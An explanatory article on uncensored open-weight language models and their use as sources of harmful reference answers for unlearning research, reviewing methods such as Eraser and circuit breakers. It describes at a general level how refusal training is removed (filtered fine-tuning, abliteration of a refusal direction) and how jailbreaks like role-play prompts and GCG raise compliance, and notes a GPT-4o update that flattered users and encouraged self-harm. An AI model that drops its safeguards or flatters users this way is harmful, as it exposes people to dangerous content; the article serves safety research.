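# Uncensored versions of open AI models as a source of harmful training responses for unlearning research

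## Open models, refusal training and uncensored versions

An uncensored model is a copy of an openly released AI language model that someone has modified to remove or weaken its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Hobbyists began to publish such models in 2023, mostly for chat, fiction and role-play. Safety researchers later began to use them in research on unlearning, which trains a model further so that it loses the ability to give certain harmful answers. Some unlearning methods need written examples of those answers, which ordinary chat models refuse to produce but uncensored models usually will.

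### Open weights

A language model is a program that computes which words are likely to follow a piece of text. Its predictions depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a report from May 2026, compares them to the knobs and dials of a machine. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let the public use the model only through a website or a programming interface. Others publish the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, use the term open-weight for any model whose weights the public can download. Well-known open-weight families include Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and the models of the French company Mistral. Most are available on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can download models.

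A developer loses control over a model once it publishes the weights. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update of GPT-4o, which ran on OpenAI's servers, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because it cannot reach the copies on other people's machines. Developers also cannot see what people ask those copies.

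### How a chat model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. The resulting base model already has most of the knowledge it will ever have, but it only continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions of the same sort. Developers turn it into a chat model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on selected examples that pair instructions with good answers. The model learns to answer in the same manner.

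In *Uncensored Models*, a blog post of May 2023, the software engineer Eric Hartford explained how early open chat models learned to refuse requests. Their developers trained them on example answers collected from ChatGPT, which OpenAI had already trained to refuse, so the examples included refusals. The new models learned from these when to decline and how to word it. Hartford printed one such example from the training data of WizardLM. The user asks for help with a word puzzle in which a spy hides the message "meet me tonight" in a list of quotations about success, and the assistant declines on the ground that espionage is illegal. A model trained on many answers like this one will also refuse harmless requests that look harmful, a fault known as over-refusal.

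Large developers also train their models on human preferences. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) describes the two common forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the chat model is then trained to give answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization leaves out the second model and adjusts the chat model's weights directly from the recorded preferences. If the judges prefer polite refusals to working answers for dangerous requests, the chat model learns to refuse such requests. Any part of the fine-tuning that has this effect is called refusal training.

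### Why the holder of the weights can undo it

Refusal training changes how a model responds to requests but leaves most of what it learned earlier in place. "The information is already in the base model," Hartford told 404 Media in *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI*. The refusals also depend on the weights, so anyone who can change the weights can change the refusals through further training. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and that protective techniques can at best make this laborious. External filters on a model's input or output offer even less protection, since a user who runs the model at home can switch them off.

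Removing a model's safety training is not very hard at present. Sokhansanj cites a team that stripped most of it from a model with 70 billion weights for less than 200 dollars, with 2024 technology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the British government commissioned, notes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to do this, and attributes the danger to highly motivated malicious actors. That is now less reassuring, because users without the skill can download a model that somebody else has already modified. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* therefore recommends that tests of open-weight models cover the worst case, including deliberate retraining.

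### How people make uncensored models

The oldest way to make an uncensored version is to filter the refusals out of a set of example conversations and fine-tune a model on the rest, so that it learns to follow instructions without learning to decline any. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from fine-tuning on data that deliberately includes harmful answers, which also makes a model better at producing them.

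Abliteration edits a model's weights directly, without retraining. It builds on a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that refusal in chat models depends on a single "direction", a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanies refusals. When an edit suppresses this pattern, the model largely stops refusing.

Merging combines the weights of an uncensored model with those of another model. Developers use it to add abilities, such as better reasoning, to a model that does not refuse.

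These modifications remove most refusals, but not all. Sokhansanj put unsafe requests to 20 modified models and to unmodified ones. The unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the requests on average, and the modified ones with 80.0%. (10a Labs, a security firm that cites an earlier preprint of the same study, gives 74.1% for the modified models.) Size made little difference, and some modified models with 14 billion weights complied as often as others with 70 billion. When the reporter for 404 Media asked one uncensored model a question about suicide, it first responded with a warning and a helpline number, and answered only after he insisted. Researchers who want harmful answers as training material therefore need to check the output of uncensored models.

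Sources differ on whether removing refusals damages the model in other ways. Sokhansanj, summarising earlier experiments, reports no substantial loss on general tasks. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, warns that abliterated models can perform measurably worse than the originals, and calls the outcome uncertain for the very largest models. The effect may well vary with the method and the model, so both can be right. A low refusal rate alone does not show that the answers are good.

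### The first makers and their reasons

Others had uncensored chat models before Hartford, and he adapted a script they had written for a model called Vicuna to filter the WizardLM data. But his post made the practice widely known and contains its fullest early defence. He conceded that a public chatbot should resist answering dangerous questions, and that this protects the company behind it, but he gave four reasons why models without refusals should also exist.

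He argued first that models that learned from ChatGPT had picked up the outlook of American popular culture and what he saw as a liberal political bias, and that every country, party and religion should be able to have its own model. He also complained that refusals get in the way of plain curiosity and legitimate work, such as writing a novel with an evil character. His third argument was based on ownership, and he wrote, "It's my computer, it should do what I want." Finally, he wanted users to be able to choose and add their own alignment (the training that shapes a model's values and limits), which required a model that followed instructions but had no alignment yet.

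The cultural argument is weaker than it looks, because Hartford filtered out "biased" answers as well as refusals. Refusals are fairly easy to recognise, but identifying bias takes judgement, and a reader asked under the post how he could remove it without adding his own. Hartford's last argument, which he called composability, has held up better. It is the closest to how researchers now use these models, as components for building something else, which may itself be a safer model.

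By 2 July 2023, *The New York Times* had reported on a new generation of chatbots without many of the guardrails of Google's and OpenAI's (Thompson, 2023, *Uncensored Chatbots Provoke a Fracas Over Free Speech*). Meanwhile, Hartford's *Dolphin* announced a larger project, a family of models patterned on Orca, a Microsoft model that had learned from GPT-4's detailed explanations. He and a group of volunteers assembled about 4.5 million examples with answers from OpenAI's models and filtered out refusals, evasions and bias so that users could add their own alignment. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the computing. "I do not oppose alignment," Hartford told 404 Media. He thought that whoever runs a service should be responsible for it, so that a Catholic charity and Planned Parenthood could each set their own limits. This assumes that users reach the model through a service,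 but people who run it on their own computers have nobody to set limits for them.

From 2024, makers of uncensored models shifted their emphasis from filtering data to editing weights. NPR counted about 600 abliterated models on Hugging Face in 2024 and more than 6,000 in May 2026, by which time they outnumbered models uncensored in other ways. Makers now combine the two approaches. According to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), Venice.ai commissioned a Dolphin model from Hartford that involved both specialised fine-tuning and an edit of the weights.

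The newer makers also argue somewhat differently from Hartford, who wrote mostly about what an owner may do with his own machine. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, a program that automates abliteration, told NPR that AI models are tools for finding and processing information, much like search engines, and that criminal use comes with any tool. He mainly objected that a handful of companies decide what is acceptable. If only the powerful have unrestricted models, he said, this will "lock in power structures forever".

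### Jailbroken, base and helpful-only models

An uncensored model is different from a jailbroken one. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse, for instance by putting the request in a role-play or in another language. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the same model will refuse the next harmful request that is put plainly. According to Sokhansanj, a jailbreak takes some skill to write and the developer may block it, whereas an uncensored model is permanently changed and answers plain questions for everyone who downloads it.

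Some studies count base models as uncensored, even though these models never had refusal training. Lin and colleagues apply the word to any model that lacks proper safeguards and can produce harmful content. The most downloaded model on their list, with over 19 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an unmodified base model. 10a Labs calls a model uncensored only if someone intentionally removed its safeguards. This narrower definition is the useful one here, because an uncensored chat model can still answer questions as a chat model does, which a base model has not learned to do.

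A helpful-only model resembles an uncensored model mainly in its behavior. It follows instructions and does not refuse, because the laboratory that built it trained it to follow instructions but left out refusal training. Laboratories normally keep such models internal and use them for research and testing. A university group without access to one can still download an uncensored model, which is an ordinary chat model whose refusals a third party has removed.

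### What unlearning needs

Suppose a chat model can explain how a magician saws an assistant in half, but its developer has trained it to refuse. The explanation is still in the weights, and a well-made jailbreak or abliteration may bring it out. Unlearning is further training intended to remove the explanation itself while leaving the model's other abilities intact. If it succeeds, the model can't explain the trick even after its refusals are removed. This is difficult because, as Casper and colleagues point out, knowledge that a model has absorbed is hard to remove or even to alter much.

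The developer prepares two sets of examples for the model that undergoes this training, called the target model. The forget set contains questions about the trick with answers that reveal the secret, and the training is meant to make such answers less likely. The retain set contains harmless material, such as the history of stage magic, the rules of bridge and some arithmetic, which is used to preserve the model's other abilities. Without it, the model might also lose much of its knowledge of related subjects, such as theatres and saws.

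In safety research, the answers in the forget set are harmful reference responses, examples of what the target model should no longer produce. A study may need thousands of them. The target model is a poor source because it refuses to answer the questions, and training it to unlearn its own refusals would make it refuse less often without removing the harmful knowledge. The developer therefore needs a second model, the generator, that will answer them.

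## Why researchers turn to uncensored models, and what else they could use

### Why somebody has to supply the answers

Many unlearning methods take a question and one harmful answer to it, and gradually change the target model's weights until the model assigns that answer a very low probability. Developers using these methods therefore need the specific wording of a harmful answer, and can't start with only a topic or an instruction to forget it.

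Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAFEERASER* that unlearning for privacy deals with things that a single word or phrase can stand for, whereas harmful knowledge typically fills a sentence or a passage. The secret of the sawing trick also needs a longer description, because it lies in how the box, the table and the assistant work together. None of those words is secret by itself, so the forget set has to contain whole answers.

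An aligned chat model will rarely write harmful responses. In *SafeLLM*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested the chat model Vicuna-7B on AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful requests. When they made the requests plainly, 5% led to a harmful response. At that rate, the full list would yield about 26 harmful responses.

Training a model to refuse more harmful questions requires only the questions. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) rejected this approach in *Eraser* because the harmful knowledge would stay in the model, and they expected an endless cycle of new jailbreaks and new defenses. They chose unlearning instead, so they also needed a source of harmful answers.

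### The argument for another model's answers

Researchers can collect harmful answers through red teaming, in which people attack a model to find out what it will produce. Lu and colleagues considered this too slow and laborious. They reasoned that different answers to the same question should be similar, so a model that forgets one may also forget the others. If so, another model can write the answers, and Lu and colleagues chose a publicly available uncensored one.

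By this reasoning, one model might start its explanation of the sawing trick with the box and another with the assistant, but both would have to mention where her legs go. Unlearning one explanation should make the other less likely too, because they share the facts that matter.

This is plausible, but making the generator's words less likely may not remove the knowledge behind them. How much the training changes what the target would have written depends on how much the two answers have in common and how widely the change spreads through the weights. The generator was also larger, with 30 billion weights compared with seven billion for the target, a chat version of Llama 2, so it may have included details that the target never knew. Training the target to forget those details takes effort without making it safer.

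Lu and colleagues found that all four kinds of jailbreak they tested worked much less often after unlearning. They also wrote 417 new requests on the 139 topics they found in AdvBench, and the protection largely carried over to these. This is good evidence that the protection extends to new wordings of a question. It doesn't directly test the original assumption, which was about different wordings of an answer, and the experiments used only one generator. A direct test would repeat the training with a second generator, or measure the probability the target model assigns to its own jailbroken answers before and after training.

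The lower attack success rate is consistent with the assumption but does not prove it. Eraser also trains the target model to keep refusing, which may explain part of the improvement. However, a control that replaced the harmful answers with random text suggests that the content of those answers matters.

Two later studies contain figures that bear on the question, though neither set out to answer it. *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026), which tests whether unlearning spares the harmless uses of a concept, compared four unmodified chat models' answers to harmless questions with reference answers written by GPT-5. The score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. The models scored between 0.18 and 0.39, and between 0.68 and 0.72 after fine-tuning on the dataset. Because the questions were harmless, refusals hardly distort the comparison.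 The low initial scores mean that competent models answer the same question in largely different words. Their answers may still state the same facts, which this score can't detect, but the resemblance that Eraser relies on can't be mainly one of wording.

Chen and colleagues report more favourable figures. They built a forget set from the answers of the seven-billion-weight version of LLaVA, a family of models that accept images as well as text, then unlearned it from both that model and the 13-billion-weight version. They used a common method that lowers the probability of the forget set while training on the retain set. The attack success rate on held-out questions fell from 64.5% to 1.6% in the smaller model and from 62.9% to 0.9% in the larger. The rate therefore fell about as much in the larger model, which was trained on another model's answers, as in the smaller, which was trained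 on its own. But the two models are closely related, and the method was crude. Afterwards, both refused almost every harmless image question that reused a prompt from the forget set.

So the assumption probably holds well enough between related models, and it is still a reasonable guess for unrelated ones, since Eraser worked.

### Jailbreaking the target

A developer can avoid the assumption by taking the answers from the target itself, as SafeLLM does. It prompts the target and checks whether the response is harmful, using a score that combines an outside classifier with the model's own assessment. If the response is harmful, SafeLLM traces the harmful words to particular parts of the network and edits those parts. If the target refuses, there is nothing to edit, so the method depends on prompts that elicit harmful answers.

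Jailbreaks raise the yield of harmful responses considerably, but unevenly. Li and colleagues used them to raise Vicuna's yield from 5% to 84.1%. Lu and colleagues had less success with Llama 2. A role-play prompt called AIM succeeded on 19.6% of the AdvBench requests, and an attack that rewrites each request in persuasive language succeeded on 67.3%, counting the most harmful of five attempts. The better attack still left about 170 of the 520 requests without a usable answer. A developer can combine several attacks, but the requests on which they all fail will be missing from the forget set, and a future jailbreak may succeed on those requests.

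Some attacks also take a lot of computation. GCG searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply when someone adds it to a request. Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested a defence in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* by running GCG for 500 rounds with 512 candidate strings in each, or 256,000 candidates for a single search. This would be a very slow way to get thousands of training answers.

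Jailbreaking can also affect the quality of the answers, because a jailbroken model often writes in the style the jailbreak imposes. In one example from Lu and colleagues, Llama 2 answered a question about insider trading in character, with a wink, and ended by reminding the user of the fines. If such a response goes into the forget set unedited, the target model learns to avoid the wink and the warning along with the advice. Jailbreaking also leaves researchers with a collection of working attacks, which they must handle as carefully as the answers.

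### Models that hardly refuse

Some ordinary models, such as LLaVA-v1.5-7B, have so little refusal training that nobody needs to uncensor them. In *The Safety Reminder*, Tang, Xin and colleagues (2025) compared LLaVA with two other image-and-text models of the same size, MiniGPTv2 and Qwen2-VL. On a set of requests whose text was openly harmful, attacks succeeded 76.3% of the time against LLaVA and 2.3% of the time against each of the others.

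Chen and colleagues used LLaVA to write their harmful reference responses. They chose 60 keywords in six categories of harm, collected 40 images for each keyword, and asked LLaVA questions about the images. They checked the responses by hand, and the finished forget set had 9,600 question-answer pairs. LLaVA was also one of the models they tested unlearning on, so that part of the experiment didn't depend on one model resembling another.

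However, when Chen and colleagues later put the training questions to the unmodified LLaVA, it gave harmful responses to only 64.1% of them and refused 10.3%. The first figure is surprisingly low, because the answers to these questions had already passed a check for harmfulness. Labelling a response as harmful involves judgement, whichever model wrote it, so the later judge may have been stricter than the people who did the filtering. The model may also have answered differently the second time.

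Tang and colleagues needed harmful text to train a "soft prompt", a short learned sequence that the system inserts while a model is writing to make it reconsider its answer. During this training, the model must already be partway into a harmful answer, so they used unsafe responses from LLaVA. Their method doesn't remove any knowledge, which shows that this kind of material is also useful outside unlearning. Tang and colleagues kept these responses private, while Chen and colleagues announced that they would release their dataset once their paper was accepted.

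A model that complies this readily leaves little need for an uncensored one, which may be why neither team used one. But developers have trained many newer models to refuse more firmly, so the ones that still answer tend to be older or smaller. These are adequate for common kinds of harmful request, but they lack the specialised knowledge that makes a more capable model dangerous.

### Answers that already exist

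The easiest way to get harmful answers is to use ones that somebody else has already collected. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning*, took theirs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of questions and answers with human labels for safety research. Their method, SKU, first teaches harmful answers to a copy of the model and then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. It also pairs each question with harmful answers to other questions, which is easy to do with a large existing collection. Refusals, which are an obstacle with chat models, weren't a problem here because the target models were pretrained models that already answered harmful prompts. The dataset saved the researchers the work of generating and labelling answers.

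Human labels are valuable because they show that people have judged the answers, and reusing public data creates no new harmful text. But people may not have written the answers, and the answers may be wrong. The developer also can't choose the questions. Liu and colleagues concede that no forget set could realistically include all harmful information. An existing set also reflects its makers' interests. Kale and Harris used a public dataset of unsafe responses that they attribute to GPT-3.5, and ended up with 2,583 harmful examples across 68 concepts. About a fifth of the examples concerned just two concepts, cybersecurity and social engineering.

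Kale and Harris dealt with the mismatch between models by fine-tuning each target on the harmful answers before unlearning them, which ensured that each target contained something to remove. This is sensible for a benchmark, which needs a known starting point. But a model may lose text it has just learned more easily than knowledge it absorbed during its original training, so a developer can't infer from the result how well the same answers would work on a model that wasn't first fine-tuned on them.

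Yousefpour and colleagues used an uncensored model to fill a gap in existing data. Their method, which is closely related to unlearning, changes a model's internal responses to harmful text. They took 10,000 examples, some harmless and some harmful, from an existing collection called WildGuardMix. They also needed pairs of answers to the same harmful request, one refusing and one complying, so they selected 10,000 harmful requests from a second dataset, WildJailbreak, and had an uncensored open model write the harmful answers. Lu and colleagues had used an uncensored model in place of a red team. Filling gaps may be the more lasting reason to use one, since public collections of harmful answers keep growing but rarely match a new experiment exactly.

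### Ordinary writing on a dangerous subject

Some methods don't need question-and-answer pairs. WMDP is a benchmark for hazardous knowledge in fields such as biosecurity and cybersecurity, and its creators also proposed an unlearning method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). Kale and Harris explain that RMU disturbs a model's internal activity when the model processes harmful material and preserves that activity for harmless material. An ordinary passage on the subject can trigger the relevant activity just as an answer can, so developers can use existing documents and no model has to write anything harmful. For technical subjects, these documents are also likely to be more accurate than an uncensored chat model's output.

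Topical text doesn't separate harmful from harmless uses of a subject. Kale and Harris give the example of chemical synthesis, which attackers can use but students and industry need. They also criticise WMDP for checking what a model retains with general tests instead of harmless questions about the same concepts. A forget set of harmful answers is narrower, since it at least shows the subject in harmful use. Some harms also have no literature to draw on. For example, AdvBench includes requests for defamation, and a textbook on libel law can't replace a defamatory article as training text.

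The choice of unlearning method doesn't determine which data researchers use. Kale and Harris ran RMU on written harmful responses to compare it with other methods, as did Yousefpour and colleagues.

### A laboratory's own helpful-only model

A laboratory that has a helpful-only model could use it as the generator. If it built that model from the same base as the target, the two would share nearly all their knowledge, and the answers should be closer to the target's own than an unrelated uncensored model's would be. The laboratory would also know exactly how it had trained the generator, unlike a researcher who downloads a stranger's modified model. If the helpful-only model already exists for testing, using it as the generator would mostly require computing time and checking the answers.

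The risk grows with the model's ability, because accurate answers from a highly capable model are more dangerous if they leak, though they are also better training material. The laboratory has to protect the model as well as its output. Outside researchers whose target is an open-weight model may be able to find an uncensored version of it, which would give them much of the same advantage, except for knowing how its maker changed it. Lu and colleagues instead used a generator that was larger than their target model and different from it.

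### Choosing a source

Uncensored models appeal to researchers largely because they are cheap to use and will attempt most questions. But their answers may be wrong or evasive, or differ from what the target model would have written, and they add new harmful text that researchers must keep safe. They could still be used in an experiment on common harmful requests. They are less suitable for advanced technical knowledge, because a fluent but mistaken answer would train the target model to forget the wrong thing.

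Uncensored models are also only one of the sources in current use. Of the seven studies, Lu and colleagues (2024) and Yousefpour and colleagues (2025) used an uncensored model, while the other five got their harmful text elsewhere. The practice therefore continued after its first example, but seven papers are too few to show how common it is in the field.

| Source of harmful text | Cost and coverage | Likeness to the target's own answers | Preferable when |
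|---|---|---|---|
| Red team | Slow and costly; people can pursue unusual cases | High, if they attack the target itself | The forget set is small and each answer matters |
| Existing labelled data, as in Liu and colleagues | Very cheap; someone else chose the questions | Uncertain | The dataset covers the right harms, or studies need a common basis for comparison |
| Weakly aligned model, as in Chen and colleagues | Cheap; limited by what an older or smaller model knows | Exact if it is also the target | The harms are common ones and the model rarely refuses |
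| Jailbroken target | Varies with the attack; resistant questions drop out | High, apart from traces of the jailbreak | The target's own wording matters more than full coverage |
| Helpful-only model | Cheap for a laboratory that already has one; broad coverage | Probably high if it shares the target's base model | The work takes place inside a laboratory with strong security |
| Topical text, as with RMU | Cheap where documents exist; poor for harms such as defamation | Not applicable, since the text contains no answers | The aim is to remove technical knowledge and the method accepts plain passages |
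| Uncensored open model, as in Lu and colleagues | Cheap; the researcher chooses the questions | Uncertain, better if it derives from the target | The experiment needs many answers to its own questions and no helpful-only model is available |

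## How a forget set is built with an uncensored model

Three studies from 2024 show how researchers build a forget set with an uncensored model and what they add to it. Lu and colleagues assembled the data for Eraser. In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared several training methods on chat models from the Llama and Mistral families to test whether a model that unlearns one harmful subject also forgets others. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) developed a method that disrupts a model's internal activity when it starts to write something harmful. They call their harmful examples a circuit breaker set, which serves the same purpose as a forget set, and Zhang and colleagues count the method as unlearning.

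### Choosing the questions

Lu and colleagues used all 520 requests in AdvBench, which cover only 139 topics, an average of almost four requests per topic. The target model therefore has several answers to unlearn on each topic, but the set covers fewer topics than its size suggests.

Zhang and colleagues took their questions from HarmBench, a benchmark of varied harmful requests and standard attacks on models. They randomly chose 100 of its 200 standard requests for training and kept the other 100 for testing. The resulting forget set is small enough for a team to read every answer.

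Zou and colleagues had the generator write the questions too. They gave an uncensored model some examples and a wide range of harm categories, and it produced short harmful requests with answers. With this method, researchers don't depend on the public lists and can generate as many examples as they want. However, the set will lack both questions and answers on subjects the generator rarely covers. For a target model that accepts images, they first had an ordinary image-and-text model describe a set of photographs, then gave the descriptions to an uncensored model, which wrote matching harmful requests and answers. The uncensored model did not need to handle images.

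### Writing and checking the answers

Eraser's generator was a repackaged copy of Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored, one of Hartford's models. A repackaged copy is a model that someone, usually not its maker, has compressed or converted to run on ordinary hardware. Compression stores each weight with fewer digits, which saves memory but may reduce accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Lexi-Uncensored, a modified version of Llama 3 that is closely related to one of their two main targets, Llama 3.1, but not to the other, a Mistral model. Their figures give some evidence on a question that Eraser left open, which is how closely another model's answers resemble what the target would write. They measured the perplexity of Lexi's answers, which shows how improbable a text is under a given model and can't be lower than 1. Before unlearning, it was 1.80 for the Llama target and 1.96 for the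 Mistral target. A perplexity of 2 means that the model gives each next word or word fragment a probability of about one half on average, so the answers were easy for both targets to predict, and only slightly easier for the Llama target.

This gives some support for using answers borrowed from another model, but perplexity measures how predictable each word is given the earlier words of the answer. A model may assign high probability to each next step of an explanation even if it would have started its own explanation at a different point.

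A person on the team then read every response and had the model regenerate any that were unsuitable. A second attempt can succeed because a language model usually picks each word at random from several likely ones. Zhang and colleagues do not report what made a response unsuitable or how many they replaced. Neither Lu and colleagues nor Zou and colleagues describe any check of the harmful answers. Without a check, some refusals will probably end up in the forget set, and the target model will unlearn them too.

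A person can easily read 100 answers, but a forget set with thousands needs an automatic judge, and judges vary widely in accuracy. For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj labelled 300 responses by hand and compared his labels with those of five language models. GPT-5 matched his labels on whether a response complied with the request 99.7% of the time, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b 94.3% and Llama 3.3 only 68.3%. A team that relied on Llama 3.3 could misjudge almost a third of its examples. These figures measure agreement with one person, and only on compliance, so a judge that reliably recognises an answer may still be unable to tell whether it is correct.

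### Keeping test questions out of the training data

If a test repeats questions from the forget set, a good result may only show that the target model has learned to avoid those particular answers. Lu and colleagues reduced this problem by writing 417 new questions, but these cover the same topics as the training questions, so they can't show whether the protection extends to new topics.

Zhang and colleagues' split is stricter, since none of the 100 test requests appears in the training data and HarmBench's makers took care to make the requests distinct. But both halves come from the same benchmark, so they may resemble each other in style more than they resemble real attackers' requests.

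Zou and colleagues also tested on HarmBench, and some of the questions their generator produced might have matched the benchmark's by chance. They therefore compared each example with HarmBench's standard requests using BLEU, a score originally devised for judging machine translation. It measures how many short word sequences two texts share and runs from 0 to 1. They dropped every example that scored above 0.3 against any request. For a separate experiment with AI agents, which can send e-mails or open web pages, they lowered the limit to 0.1.

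This kind of filter catches copies and close variants but misses paraphrases. "How does a magician saw an assistant in half?" and "Explain the illusion in which a woman seems to be cut in two" have the same answer but almost no words in common, so their similarity score would be close to zero. The training data may therefore still cover many of the same subjects as the test.

### Adding refusals and harmless examples

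Unlearning makes a harmful answer unlikely but doesn't give the model another answer to use instead. When Zhang and colleagues left refusals out of the training, both of their main target models responded to harmful questions with meaningless repeated fragments. Their full forget set therefore pairs each harmful answer with a refusal. They generated the refusals by instructing GPT-4o to decline each question and explain why.

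Lu and colleagues instead put the harmful questions to the original Llama 2 and recorded its refusals. This preserves the target model's own way of declining, but it works only if the model already refuses reliably. If the model answers a question, its harmful answer becomes one of the responses that training is meant to preserve.

Refusals were also an obstacle for Zou and colleagues. Their method needs the target's internal activity to resemble its activity during a harmful answer, but a harmful request triggers Llama 3's refusal training. They found that deleting the requests and keeping only the harmful answers helped, so that the model reads each answer as if it had already started to comply. They also added extra refusals to Llama 3's retain set, because their training could otherwise have damaged its ability to refuse.

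A retain set can be quite general. Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary exchanges with a chatbot, or ten for every harmful question. Zou and colleagues combined UltraChat with XSTest, a set of harmless questions that look harmful, to discourage over-refusal. Since they had trained on XSTest, it was no longer a fair test, so they measured over-refusal on 500 requests from real chatbot users instead. Zhang and colleagues kept XSTest for testing.

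Lu and colleagues built their retain set from the harmful answers. In a trial that used only the forget set, Llama 2 could no longer list everyday uses of a chemical that also occurs in bomb recipes, although the original model had listed nine. To prevent this, they had GPT-3.5 extract the things named in each harmful answer, turned each into a harmless question with one of ten templates, and recorded the original target model's reply. For the sawing trick, the questions might ask what a saw is for or where to find a table. This is a sensible way to protect related harmless knowledge, but it covers only things that appear in the generator's answers. If an answer leaves out the mirror that the trick requires, the retain set will contain no question about mirrors.

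| | Lu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Zou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main target models | Llama-2-chat-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 |
| Harmful questions | All 520 in AdvBench | 100 of HarmBench's 200 standard requests | Written by the generator, number not stated |
| Generator | Compressed copy of Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored | Llama-3-8B-Lexi-Uncensored | Unnamed uncensored model |
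| Check of harmful answers | None described | By hand, with unsuitable answers generated again | None described |
| Separation from the test | Training questions reused, plus 417 new ones on the same topics | Separate results for the other 100 HarmBench requests | Examples with a BLEU score above 0.3 against HarmBench removed |
| Refusals | The target's own | Written by GPT-4o | Extra refusals in the retain set for Llama 3 |
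| Harmless examples | Questions about things named in the harmful answers | 1,000 UltraChat conversations | UltraChat and XSTest |

### When the generator refuses

Uncensored models still refuse some requests. Sokhansanj measured an average compliance rate of 80.0%, counting partial answers as well as full ones. At that rate, a single pass through AdvBench would yield about 416 answers, some of them incomplete, and leave about 104 requests unanswered. Repeated attempts would yield answers to some of those.

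The average only roughly predicts how often a particular generator will comply. Compliance varied between the modified models with a standard deviation of 11.4 percentage points, and Sokhansanj did not test Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored or Lexi. He used 50 requests, chosen partly with European and Chinese regulations in mind. Some would be harmless in many countries, such as a request for a poem praising Taiwan's sovereignty. The requests for harmful instructions, such as help with phishing, are closer to what an unlearning study needs. Compliance with these rose from almost zero in the unmodified models to more than 75% in the modified ones.

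The missing answers are also unlikely to be spread evenly across topics. Modified models complied least often with requests for biased or discriminatory content. A forget set that starts with equal numbers of questions on fraud and discrimination may therefore end up with fewer usable answers on discrimination, unless someone fills the gap.

The word "uncensored" in a model's name is a poor guide to which kinds of harmful text the model will produce, and one that readily answers questions about fraud may still produce little hate speech. In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) gave 2,400 prompts to a range of models and used a classifier to count hateful responses. An uncensored version of Llama-2-7B produced them 10% of the time, compared with 6.3% for Meta's own chat version. An abliterated version of Gemma-2-2B produced them 0.8%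 of the time, compared with 0.6% for Google's original. Hawkins and colleagues suspected that the makers had used different data, but the models' documentation was too thin to confirm it. Abliteration may also have had little effect because it stops a model from refusing without teaching it to be abusive, and most of the prompts were passages to continue, which models have little reason to refuse.

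### Vague and false answers

An answer can comply with a harmful request and still contain little knowledge. One of the harmful answers that Zhang and colleagues print, about airport security, lists generic steps familiar from thrillers. Unlearning this answer makes the target model less likely to produce those steps, but it removes little specialised knowledge because the answer contains hardly any.

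False answers are a more serious problem. If the generator's answer describes the sawn assistant as a hologram, unlearning will train the target to avoid mentioning holograms and leave its information about the box intact.

None of the three studies reports how many of its harmful answers were accurate, and the compliance figures don't measure accuracy. Measuring it would require specialists in each subject. For the most dangerous subjects, it would also mean confirming that the instructions work, which is a good reason to leave those subjects out of this kind of forget set.

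Tests of how uncensoring affects a model's abilities provide some indirect evidence. Arditi and colleagues, whose finding led to abliteration, reported that suppressing refusals changed most knowledge and reasoning scores very little but lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test whose questions invite popular misconceptions. The reason is unclear. TruthfulQA touches on conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to subjects a model would refuse to discuss, so the edit may have affected these answers in particular. It may also have made the models more likely to repeat common misconceptions, in which case abliterated generators would put more of them into a forget set. The result doesn't carry over directly to Eraser's generator, because Hartford made it by fine-tuning.

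The modified models in the compliance study also showed signs of damage. They gave nonsensical responses 2.6% of the time and failed with an error 0.6% of the time, while the unmodified ones did neither. However, 12 of the 20 modified models had been converted to a format for ordinary computers and none of the unmodified ones had been, so the conversion may have caused some of the failures. At these rates, about 17 of 520 answers would be useless, which is a much smaller problem than the refusals and easier to spot.

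Sokhansanj also cites a team that had an uncensored model write simple malware, then refined it with a more capable model whose safeguards were intact. If that is typical, uncensored models write answers that are harmful enough to pass a check but less advanced than a stronger model could produce. This would matter most when the target model is more capable than the uncensored one, because the forget set would miss the knowledge that makes the target more dangerous.

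### One generator's habits

If one model writes all the answers, its writing habits appear throughout the forget set. After training, Zhang and colleagues' target models were very unlikely to open a harmful answer with a stock phrase such as "Here's a plan", but they still used such phrases in harmless ones. In a reply about business etiquette in Japan, the probability of the opening word "Here" fell only from 0.934 to 0.928.

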